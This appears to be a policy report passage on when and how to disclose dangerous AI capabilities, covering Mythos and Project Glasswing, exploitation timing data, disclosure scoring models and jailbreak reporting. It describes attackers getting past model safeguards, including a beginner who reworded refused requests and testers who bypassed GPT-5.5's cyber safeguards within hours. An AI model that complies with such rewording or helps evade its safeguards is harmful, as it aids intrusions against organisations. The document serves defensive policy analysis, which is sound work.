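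A notice about a software flaw is much more useful to an attacker than the news that a restricted AI model exists. The notice identifies the program and often the faulty part, and the attacker can start work with tools they already have. The draft post about Mythos contained nothing comparable. A post showing what a deployed model can do is much closer to a flaw notice. In the Grok case, requests peaked two days after Musk's posts.

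### How long attackers take now

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited software flaws, first saw evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025 and for another 495 in the first half of 2026. The breakdown below uses the counts in its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). "Publication" means the day a flaw appeared in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
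|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years after | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| 2–4 years after | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years after | 12.6% | 11.1% |

In both periods, attackers had exploited about 38% of these flaws by a month after publication, but in the later period fewer of those attacks came before publication and more came just after it. The share of flaws exploited only after more than a year also fell, from 36% to 30%. The figures in the first row don't follow a steady trend, as VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6% for 2024.

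Other figures do point to faster attacks. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Schappert (2026) went much further, writing in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* that Mythos had in effect cut the time available for patching from days to a few hours. VulnCheck's data show no such drop, but they end in June, less than three months after Anthropic announced the model, when few attackers could have used it.

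These delays apply only to flaws that attackers did exploit. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw first exploitation of 1.4 flaws for every 100 published. An organisation cannot tell from the table whether or when attackers will exploit a new flaw. The first evidence of an attack may also come well after the attack.

Some of the most harmful attackers hardly depend on publication. According to VulnCheck (2026), researchers first identified 56.4% of the new flaws used in ransomware attacks in 2025 because criminals were already exploiting them. In January 2026, about a third of the flaws still had no published or commercially available attack code. The volume of published attack code grew, but AI generated much of the new code and some of it did not work, so criminals who relied on it would have wasted time testing it.

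So far there is little sign that attackers are rushing to exploit flaws found by AI. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 14 out of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity says the evidence suggests that leading AI models are so far more likely to help defenders than attackers (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Infosecurity Magazine).

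That may be right, but these figures can't establish it. A flaw is usually counted because a defender found it with AI and reported it. When a criminal finds one with AI, outsiders don't know how it was found, so they record it as an ordinary flaw. The 1.3% is also almost the same as the rate for software flaws in general, so attackers don't seem to treat AI-discovered flaws differently once the flaws are public.

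### How criminals take up AI

Showing that a model can help a criminal is easier than finding out whether criminals use it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse into three stages. The first, plausibility, tests whether the system can do the harmful thing at least once. The second, performance, measures how well, reliably and cheaply it does so compared with the tools criminals already have. In the third, observed use, researchers look for real cases and ask who is misusing the system, for what and how often.

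Expectations at the first two stages are often wrong. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The problem turned out to be criminals who used encryption to hide from the police. The tests of Mythos belong to the first two stages. For the third, researchers can study incident reports, AI companies' monitoring and the forums where criminals discuss their work.

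Some forum members try a new tool almost at once. The security company Check Point found a post from 21 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, in which a forum member shared a program for encrypting files. He said it was the first program he had written and that OpenAI's model had helped him finish it.

Most forum members were slower to act. When the security company Sophos looked at four criminal forums in 2023, it found about 100 posts on AI on two of them, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period. Many of those who discussed AI doubted that it was useful, or suspected that the AI tools on sale were scams. People on these forums often cheat one another, so hearing about a capability does not necessarily give them good reason to believe it is real.

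*Malla* (Zilong Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 criminal services built on language models and traced them to eight underlying models. The sellers had mostly repackaged models that others had trained. One well-known service, WormGPT, went on sale in mid-2023 and reportedly used GPT-J, an open-weight model released in June 2021. Criminals had therefore had access to GPT-J for two years before WormGPT went on sale, but ChatGPT had shown the public what such models could do only about seven months earlier. A lack of attention may explain the delay, though GPT-J also wrote fairly poorly and took skill to adapt.

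Forum studies miss the most capable criminals and state hackers, who don't discuss their methods where researchers can read them, and boasting is common on forums. These studies also cover models that mostly wrote text, whereas newer models can carry out much of an attack.

Later cases suggest that attackers start using newer models within months. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, less than four months after Claude Code became generally available.

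The other case involved a young man in Addis Ababa with little skill. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how the research group OALABS obtained the working files he had left on a hacked computer. He had also edited his CV on that computer, so the researchers knew his full name. He had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His requests were often vague, and the models did most of the technical work. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models objected ten times, and each time he got the help he wanted by rewording the request.

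Both attackers used deployed models, so these cases show how quickly people act on access, not whether news of a restricted model changes what attackers do. The Discord group that used Mythos without permission is better evidence that it does, since its members looked for the model because they knew it existed. But they were hobbyists with a contractor's login, and most criminals don't have that kind of access.

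### Did secrecy about Mythos matter?

Uren argued in June 2026 that keeping dangerous models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle". He wrote that open-weight models were already useful to skilled attackers, and that governments should prepare for anyone being able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. In May, Schneier (2026) had pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from the user. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its restrictions on Mythos, or had imposed them because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

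AISI, by contrast, describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems. Epoch AI thinks that if the Mythos models' abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. If so, a delay of a few months would help defenders.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic could have tried to hide the existence of Mythos, restrict its use, or both. The evidence from GPT-5.5 suggests that hiding its existence for longer would have achieved little, since OpenAI was building a similar model and within weeks would have shown publicly what such models could do. That evidence does not show that restricting the use of Mythos was pointless.

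Whether the restriction gained much time depends on which model counts as equivalent to Mythos Preview. AISI published its comparison with GPT-5.5 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Many organisations need longer than that for a full fix, which took a median of 43 days in the Verizon study. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after 211 days, almost five times the median.

Attackers could probably get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. AISI's testers needed six hours to find a way past all the cyber safeguards they tried, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. The man in Addis Ababa got past the safeguards on older models without any special skill. An attacker who does this still depends on a company that may notice and close the account, so this access is less dependable than having the weights.

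GPT-5.5 was also weaker than the version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners had, mainly at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos was better than earlier models at discovering them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. The start-up AISLE said small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. The restriction kept little from attackers if they mainly lack new flaws to exploit, but a good deal if they mainly lack the skill to turn a flaw into a working attack. In July, Kimi K3 still failed completely at the most serious kind of attack code, so the restriction would have kept that skill from them until at least then.

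Uren's example supports a narrower claim than his conclusion. It shows that a beginner can break into ordinary companies with models that were no longer the best, so restricting Mythos did not protect businesses with weak security. To break into a bank with good security, an attacker may need abilities that only the best models had. Uren himself wrote that open-weight models could not yet run fully automated campaigns.

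Sceptics also point out that no cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 fit this, as the share of flaws exploited before publication fell. But there would be no catastrophe either if the danger was exaggerated or if safeguards and early patches were working. A better test would compare the number of attacks after November on programs whose maintainers had early access to Mythos with the number on similar programs whose maintainers did not.

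The 12 days of secrecy that Anthropic lost through the leak probably made very little difference to attackers. Restricting access had a larger effect, perhaps a delay of several months for attackers who needed the strongest abilities and could not rely on a commercial account.

### Why biology may be different

Almost all of this evidence is about hacking, and AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about other capabilities. Hackers can automate attacks, try thousands of targets in a day and learn from each failure. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may lose months to a failed attempt. Al-Qaeda's programme ran for more than two years without producing a weapon. Most such attackers probably take much longer than hackers to use a capability after learning of it.

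In other respects biology is worse for defenders. Most biological AI tools are open-weight models, so many attackers lack only the knowledge that a dangerous capability exists. General-purpose open-weight models may also help attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models CAISI compared it with, and anyone who runs such a model privately can get around its safeguards.

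It is also harder to tell whether a biological capability is real. Goldstein and Sastry discuss a 2023 exercise in which students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but it did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear results. An attacker who believed the first reports might have chosen a chatbot that gave no real advantage.

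There have been too few biological attacks to draw up a table like VulnCheck's. Even if there were enough to calculate a typical delay, it would be a poor guide to how much time defenders have. A typical delay is useful to a company with thousands of software flaws to patch, because the company can survive patching a few of them late. But with a pathogen that spreads from person to person, one unusually fast and skilled attacker could do more harm than all the slow ones together.

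## Telling defenders first

AI companies already use coordinated vulnerability disclosure for the software flaws their models find. Some researchers want to handle the models' capabilities similarly, although no single company can eliminate a capability everywhere with a patch.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure grew out of dissatisfaction with two older practices, both described in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). In direct disclosure, the finder of a flaw negotiated privately with the software's developer and the two might tell nobody else, so the developer could leave the flaw unfixed for years. In full disclosure, the finder published the flaw immediately, sometimes before the developer knew about it. Under the coordinated approach, which is now the norm, the developer gets a fixed period to release a fix before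 the details are published.

The deadline matters as much as the secrecy, because it gives a slow developer a reason to hurry. The conventional deadline is 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes early. If the finder and the developer cannot agree, or several companies share the flaw, a neutral body can coordinate the disclosure. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken such reports since 1988.

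According to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), machine-learning researchers tended to publish flaws in algorithms without first warning the people who built or used them.

### Scoring the order of events

Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, set out to measure how well coordinated disclosure works. Their model follows six events in the life of a flaw:

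- V: the developer of the faulty software learns of the flaw.
- F: a fix is ready.
- D: users have installed the fix.
- P: the public learns of the flaw.
- X: someone publishes a working exploit.
- A: attackers use the flaw.

Six events can occur in 720 orders. A developer must know of a flaw before fixing it, and the fix must exist before users can install it, which leaves 120 orders. The model also assumes that a published exploit immediately alerts the public and that public news immediately alerts the developer, which reduces the number to 70.

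CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists 12 pairs of events in which one should come before the other, and scores each history by the number of pairs in the right order. The best history, V-F-D-P-X-A, scores 12, and the worst, A-X-P-V-F-D, scores 0.

Some pairs come out right by luck. To estimate how often, CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* treats every event that could happen next as equally likely. At the start these are V, P, X and A. The developer learns first a quarter of the time. Attacks come first another quarter of the time, and the developer then has one chance in three of being next. In the remaining cases the public knows before the developer does. The chance that the developer knows before the public is therefore

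1/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/3

The same method gives the other figures:

| | Before the public knows | Before an exploit is public | Before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer aware | 33% | 67% | 75% |
| Fix ready | 11% | 33% | 38% |
| Fix installed | 4% | 17% | 19% |

The three remaining pairs are public awareness before a public exploit (50%), public awareness before attacks (67%) and a public exploit before attacks (50%). CERT/CC includes the last pair because attackers have a larger advantage when they use an exploit nobody else has seen, but it is not recommending that people publish exploits.

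CERT/CC then gives more credit for successes that are less likely to happen by luck. If two events would fall in the desired order by luck with probability *f*, getting them in that order adds −log(*f*) to a measure of skill. Getting a fix installed before the public hears of the flaw counts more than eleven times as much as the developer knowing about the flaw before attacks begin.

Real events are not equally likely, so the percentages are useful for comparison but are not a forecast. CERT/CC acknowledges that the model also ignores time. A fix that users install an hour before the first attack scores the same as one they installed a year before. The defenders' margin measures this gap in days.

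The scheme applies fairly well to AI capabilities if "fix" means any countermeasure. Suppose a customer posts a dangerous request and its result. The post discloses the method and alerts the public and the developer, and misuse begins before anyone has a countermeasure. This order, X-P-V-A-F-D, scores 3 out of 12 and is the most likely of the 70 orders if events happen at random.

### From finder to coordinator to defenders

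O'Brien and colleagues propose a process in which a *finder* reports to a *coordinator*, preferably a US government office, which passes the report to *defenders*. The finder may be the developer, a contracted testing firm, an independent researcher or a government evaluator.

In the cyber scenario, the developer discovers the dangerous capability. The coordinator decides how urgent the developer's report is and sends it to CISA, which runs its own tests, finds the results alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and limits its release.

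A central office could notice that two companies had reported the same ability, which neither company would know. It could also reach defenders a developer has no contact with. O'Brien and colleagues say the office would need technical expertise, the trust of companies and agencies, independence from both, and very strong security. The security would be needed because a collection of reports on what AI can do to a power grid would attract thieves.

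Companies have reasons not to report dangerous capabilities. They fear that officials will leak trade secrets and that a bad result will lead regulators to investigate. Testing itself can be legally risky, because someone who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets may be breaking the law on classified information.

The analogy with software flaws is weakest on deadlines. A flaw report goes to one developer, who can say when the fix will be ready, whereas a capability report goes to hospitals, water companies and software maintainers. They finish preparing their defences at very different times, and some never finish. They need to be ready before attackers get an equivalent model, and no coordinator can postpone that date by agreement.

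The scenario also optimistically assumes a year's lead over the rival state, an agency that can repeat the developer's tests, and operators who patch what they are told to patch. Events in 2026 tested some of these assumptions.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was both finder and coordinator in Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) listed the launch partners as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

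CISA leads the response in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. But CISA and the EU reportedly had no access to Mythos Preview at first, so neither could use it to check its own systems.

The capability was public knowledge, so only the individual flaws stayed secret. According to Anthropic, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about six weeks, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before.

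Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned it separately and keeps a public tally. The May figures below come from Anthropic and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
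|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and the maintainers patched about three a day. The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%.

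The count of patches is disputed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. But some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so even 629 may be too low. The tally counts a patch as soon as the maintainer releases it, so it measures F in the six-event model, which comes before D.

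Every stage can go only as fast as people can work. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had sent most of its reports without that check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them. Other maintainers asked it to slow down. By Anthropic's count in May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched.

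Companies with staff and control of their own code moved faster, so they benefited most from the head start. Customers of a Claude code-scanning product, which ran on a generally available model, used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Two days after the November count, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had probably reached Mythos Preview's level. From then on, defenders no longer had a head start on the 4,458 flaws still open. Many of those flaws are minor and an attacker still has to find each one, which reduces the risk. By November, VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them.

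### Who had access later

In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

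A week later Anthropic released two successors. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners. Within days Anthropic suspended access to both because of the US order against foreign users. It restored Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). In the meantime, partners who had just received Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost it, so defenders who rely on a hosted model can lose access as easily as attackers can.

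On 6 October Anthropic replaced the partner list with a programme of three access tiers that security professionals apply for. Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier.

### The Paraphrase Project

The protein-design tools that Microsoft's Paraphrase Project studied were already public, so its researchers could not restrict access to them and could only keep quiet about what the tools made possible.

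In late 2023, the researchers began using AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. They ran the variants through four programs that DNA companies use to screen orders. The programs flagged the natural proteins but missed many of the variants. One flagged only 23% of the variants, according to *Science*'s news report on the study. After software updates, the programs flagged on average 72% of all the variants and 97% of those most likely to work as toxins.

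The team told screening companies, biosecurity groups and government officials, and helped write the updates. It first described the finding publicly in a preprint in December 2024, and the full paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The embargo lasted about a year for the general finding and almost two for the full paper.

As with the deployed model in the timing example, each day of secrecy gave defenders another day to prepare. On the six-event scale, the vendor knew about the flaw (V), a fix was ready (F) and most of the deployment was done (D) before the public found out (P). That order would happen by luck about one time in 27.

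Luck may still have played a part, because the tools were public and the idea was fairly easy to come up with, so someone else could have made the same discovery and told nobody. The researchers never produced the toxins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked. The updated programs still miss about 3% of the most worrying variants, and the update does not help with companies that do not screen their orders.

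It succeeded partly because there were few defenders to tell. A few screening programs serve much of the industry, so updating them could protect most orders. Glasswing, by contrast, had to reach hundreds of separate software projects.

### How many to tell

The chance of a leak grows with the length of an embargo as well as with the number of recipients. Suppose that 50 organisations receive a confidential warning and that each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any month. Over three months that makes 150 chances, and the probability of at least one leak is

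1 − 0.995^150 ≈ 53%

These figures are invented, but they show how quickly a small risk grows:

| Recipients | Leak within one month | Leak within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 14% |
| 50 | 22% | 53% |
| 200 | 63% | 95% |

The formula assumes that each organisation leaks independently of the others and with the same probability every month. In practice, several may share a careless supplier. If the average risk stays at 0.5%, shared causes like this make leaks cluster, so the chance of three months without any leak is higher than 47%. An organisation might also grow careless because it believes the secret is already out, which would lower that chance.

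Telling a 51st recipient would raise the three-month risk of a leak by only 0.7 percentage points. This is worth doing if the recipient's preparation would prevent more harm than 0.7% of what a leak would cause. A company that runs a national power grid probably meets that test, but a firm that only wants to stay informed does not.

An embargo can also fail because some software companies respond to a confidential warning by publishing their fix at once, which leaves the others exposed (jericho.blog, 2026). Attackers study patches to see what changed, so even a fix released without comment can reveal the flaw.

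Someone else may find the same flaw. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that from January it would cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that the company is seeing more rediscoveries. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this. The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to over 1,600 in November, though some may be repeats within Anthropic's own list.

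If outsiders had a 10% chance each month of rediscovering the secret in the example, the chance that it survived a three-month embargo would fall from 47% to 34%. The chance that it survived a one-month embargo would be 70%. This is a good reason for a shorter deadline, but volunteer maintainers would have no more time each week to fix the flaws. Anthropic admits that some serious flaws it reported have passed even the old 90-day limit without publication, and it has given their maintainers another 30 days. It will also allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

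### Outside finders

An outsider who discovers that a released model will help with something dangerous often has nobody to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe this problem for jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak gives attackers access to an existing capability that the developer thought it had blocked.

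They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher who has signed such an agreement may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

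Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google refers people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked across many harmful subjects, and included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

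Both writers work at AI safety research groups, and Gleave's group tests models for developers, so they have a professional interest in better treatment for testers. But their account fits companies' incentives, because a company that acknowledges a report creates a record that a court might later use against it. A researcher who gets no answer, or refuses to stay silent for ever, can still post the jailbreak on X, where attackers will read it the same day as the developer.

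Anthropic already has a better arrangement for one product, Fable 5. After the government intervened over that model, the company opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of it. Anyone can report without signing a confidentiality agreement, warn other companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to offer the same for biological and chemical risks. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo.

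That is close to O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator, except that it would be outside government. Researchers from several US universities took a first step in July 2026 by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

### What developers must tell governments

The 2023 US order that made developers report test results to the federal government is no longer in force. California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. Developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An alarming test result does not usually count as a critical safety incident, because the term mostly covers harm that has already happened, or a model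 that has escaped control or deceived its developer.

The largest developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. In the worked example, defenders needed 90 days to prepare. If a summary arrives three months after the discovery, all of that time could pass before anyone outside the company has begun preparing.

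In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, a set amount of training computation. Officials then know that a powerful model is coming, but not whether it has a specific dangerous capability, such as hacking a bank. Companies must also assess the gravest risks of such models and report serious incidents without undue delay.

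Governments may now receive warnings sooner, but neither law requires officials to pass them on to a software maintainer or a DNA company. The last step in O'Brien and colleagues' process, from coordinator to defender, is still voluntary.

### Objections to restricted access

Glasswing's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, among them Amazon and Google, which are also investors in Anthropic. The partners had months to use a model that their smaller competitors could not buy, and they used it for more than fixing shared software. Anthropic reports that the model helped one partner, a bank, stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Other banks would have wanted the same help.

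It makes sense to begin with large firms, since a flaw fixed in Windows or Chrome protects everyone who uses them, including competitors. This justifies access for the teams that maintain such products, but hardly for every department of the same company. An AI developer could choose recipients by how many people depend on their software, publish the criteria and let others apply. Anthropic moved in this direction in June and October. It also offers maintainers free scans by its strongest models (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers receive the resulting reports without prior human review, and get no extra labour to deal with them. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had judged that 19 of 34 such reports were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones, with nine still to assess.

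Others see the restriction as advertising. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Garrity notes that the flaws he traced to Anthropic make up about 0.5% of all those published in 2026.

A company can profit from a true warning, so the profit motive is little evidence against it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview itself and found it stronger than earlier models. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June, about 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Other models and a general rush to search for flaws must account for some of that, but the increase is hard to explain if the project was only publicity. Garrity's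 0.5% is a share of published flaws, and most of what Anthropic reported is not yet public. The criticism is more persuasive about results than about ability, because 37,966 possible flaws were found but only 629 were patched.

Secrecy also delays scrutiny, because during an embargo outsiders cannot tell whether the danger is real, whether the developer chose the right recipients or whether anyone is fixing anything. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the text of the report. The hash does not reveal the report, but once the report is public, anyone can confirm that the two match. This stops the company from quietly rewriting its findings later, though it does not show that a finding was serious or even correct.

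Outside testers can check a developer's claim about how strong its model is before the public can, as the institute did with Mythos Preview. For the developer's other claims, the best protection is a fixed end date for the secrecy, provided the developer keeps to it. The Paraphrase Project's researchers eventually put their methods through peer review and published the screening programs' failures along with the fix. The first real test for Glasswing will come when Anthropic publishes the overdue reports, after the extra 30 days it has given the maintainers.
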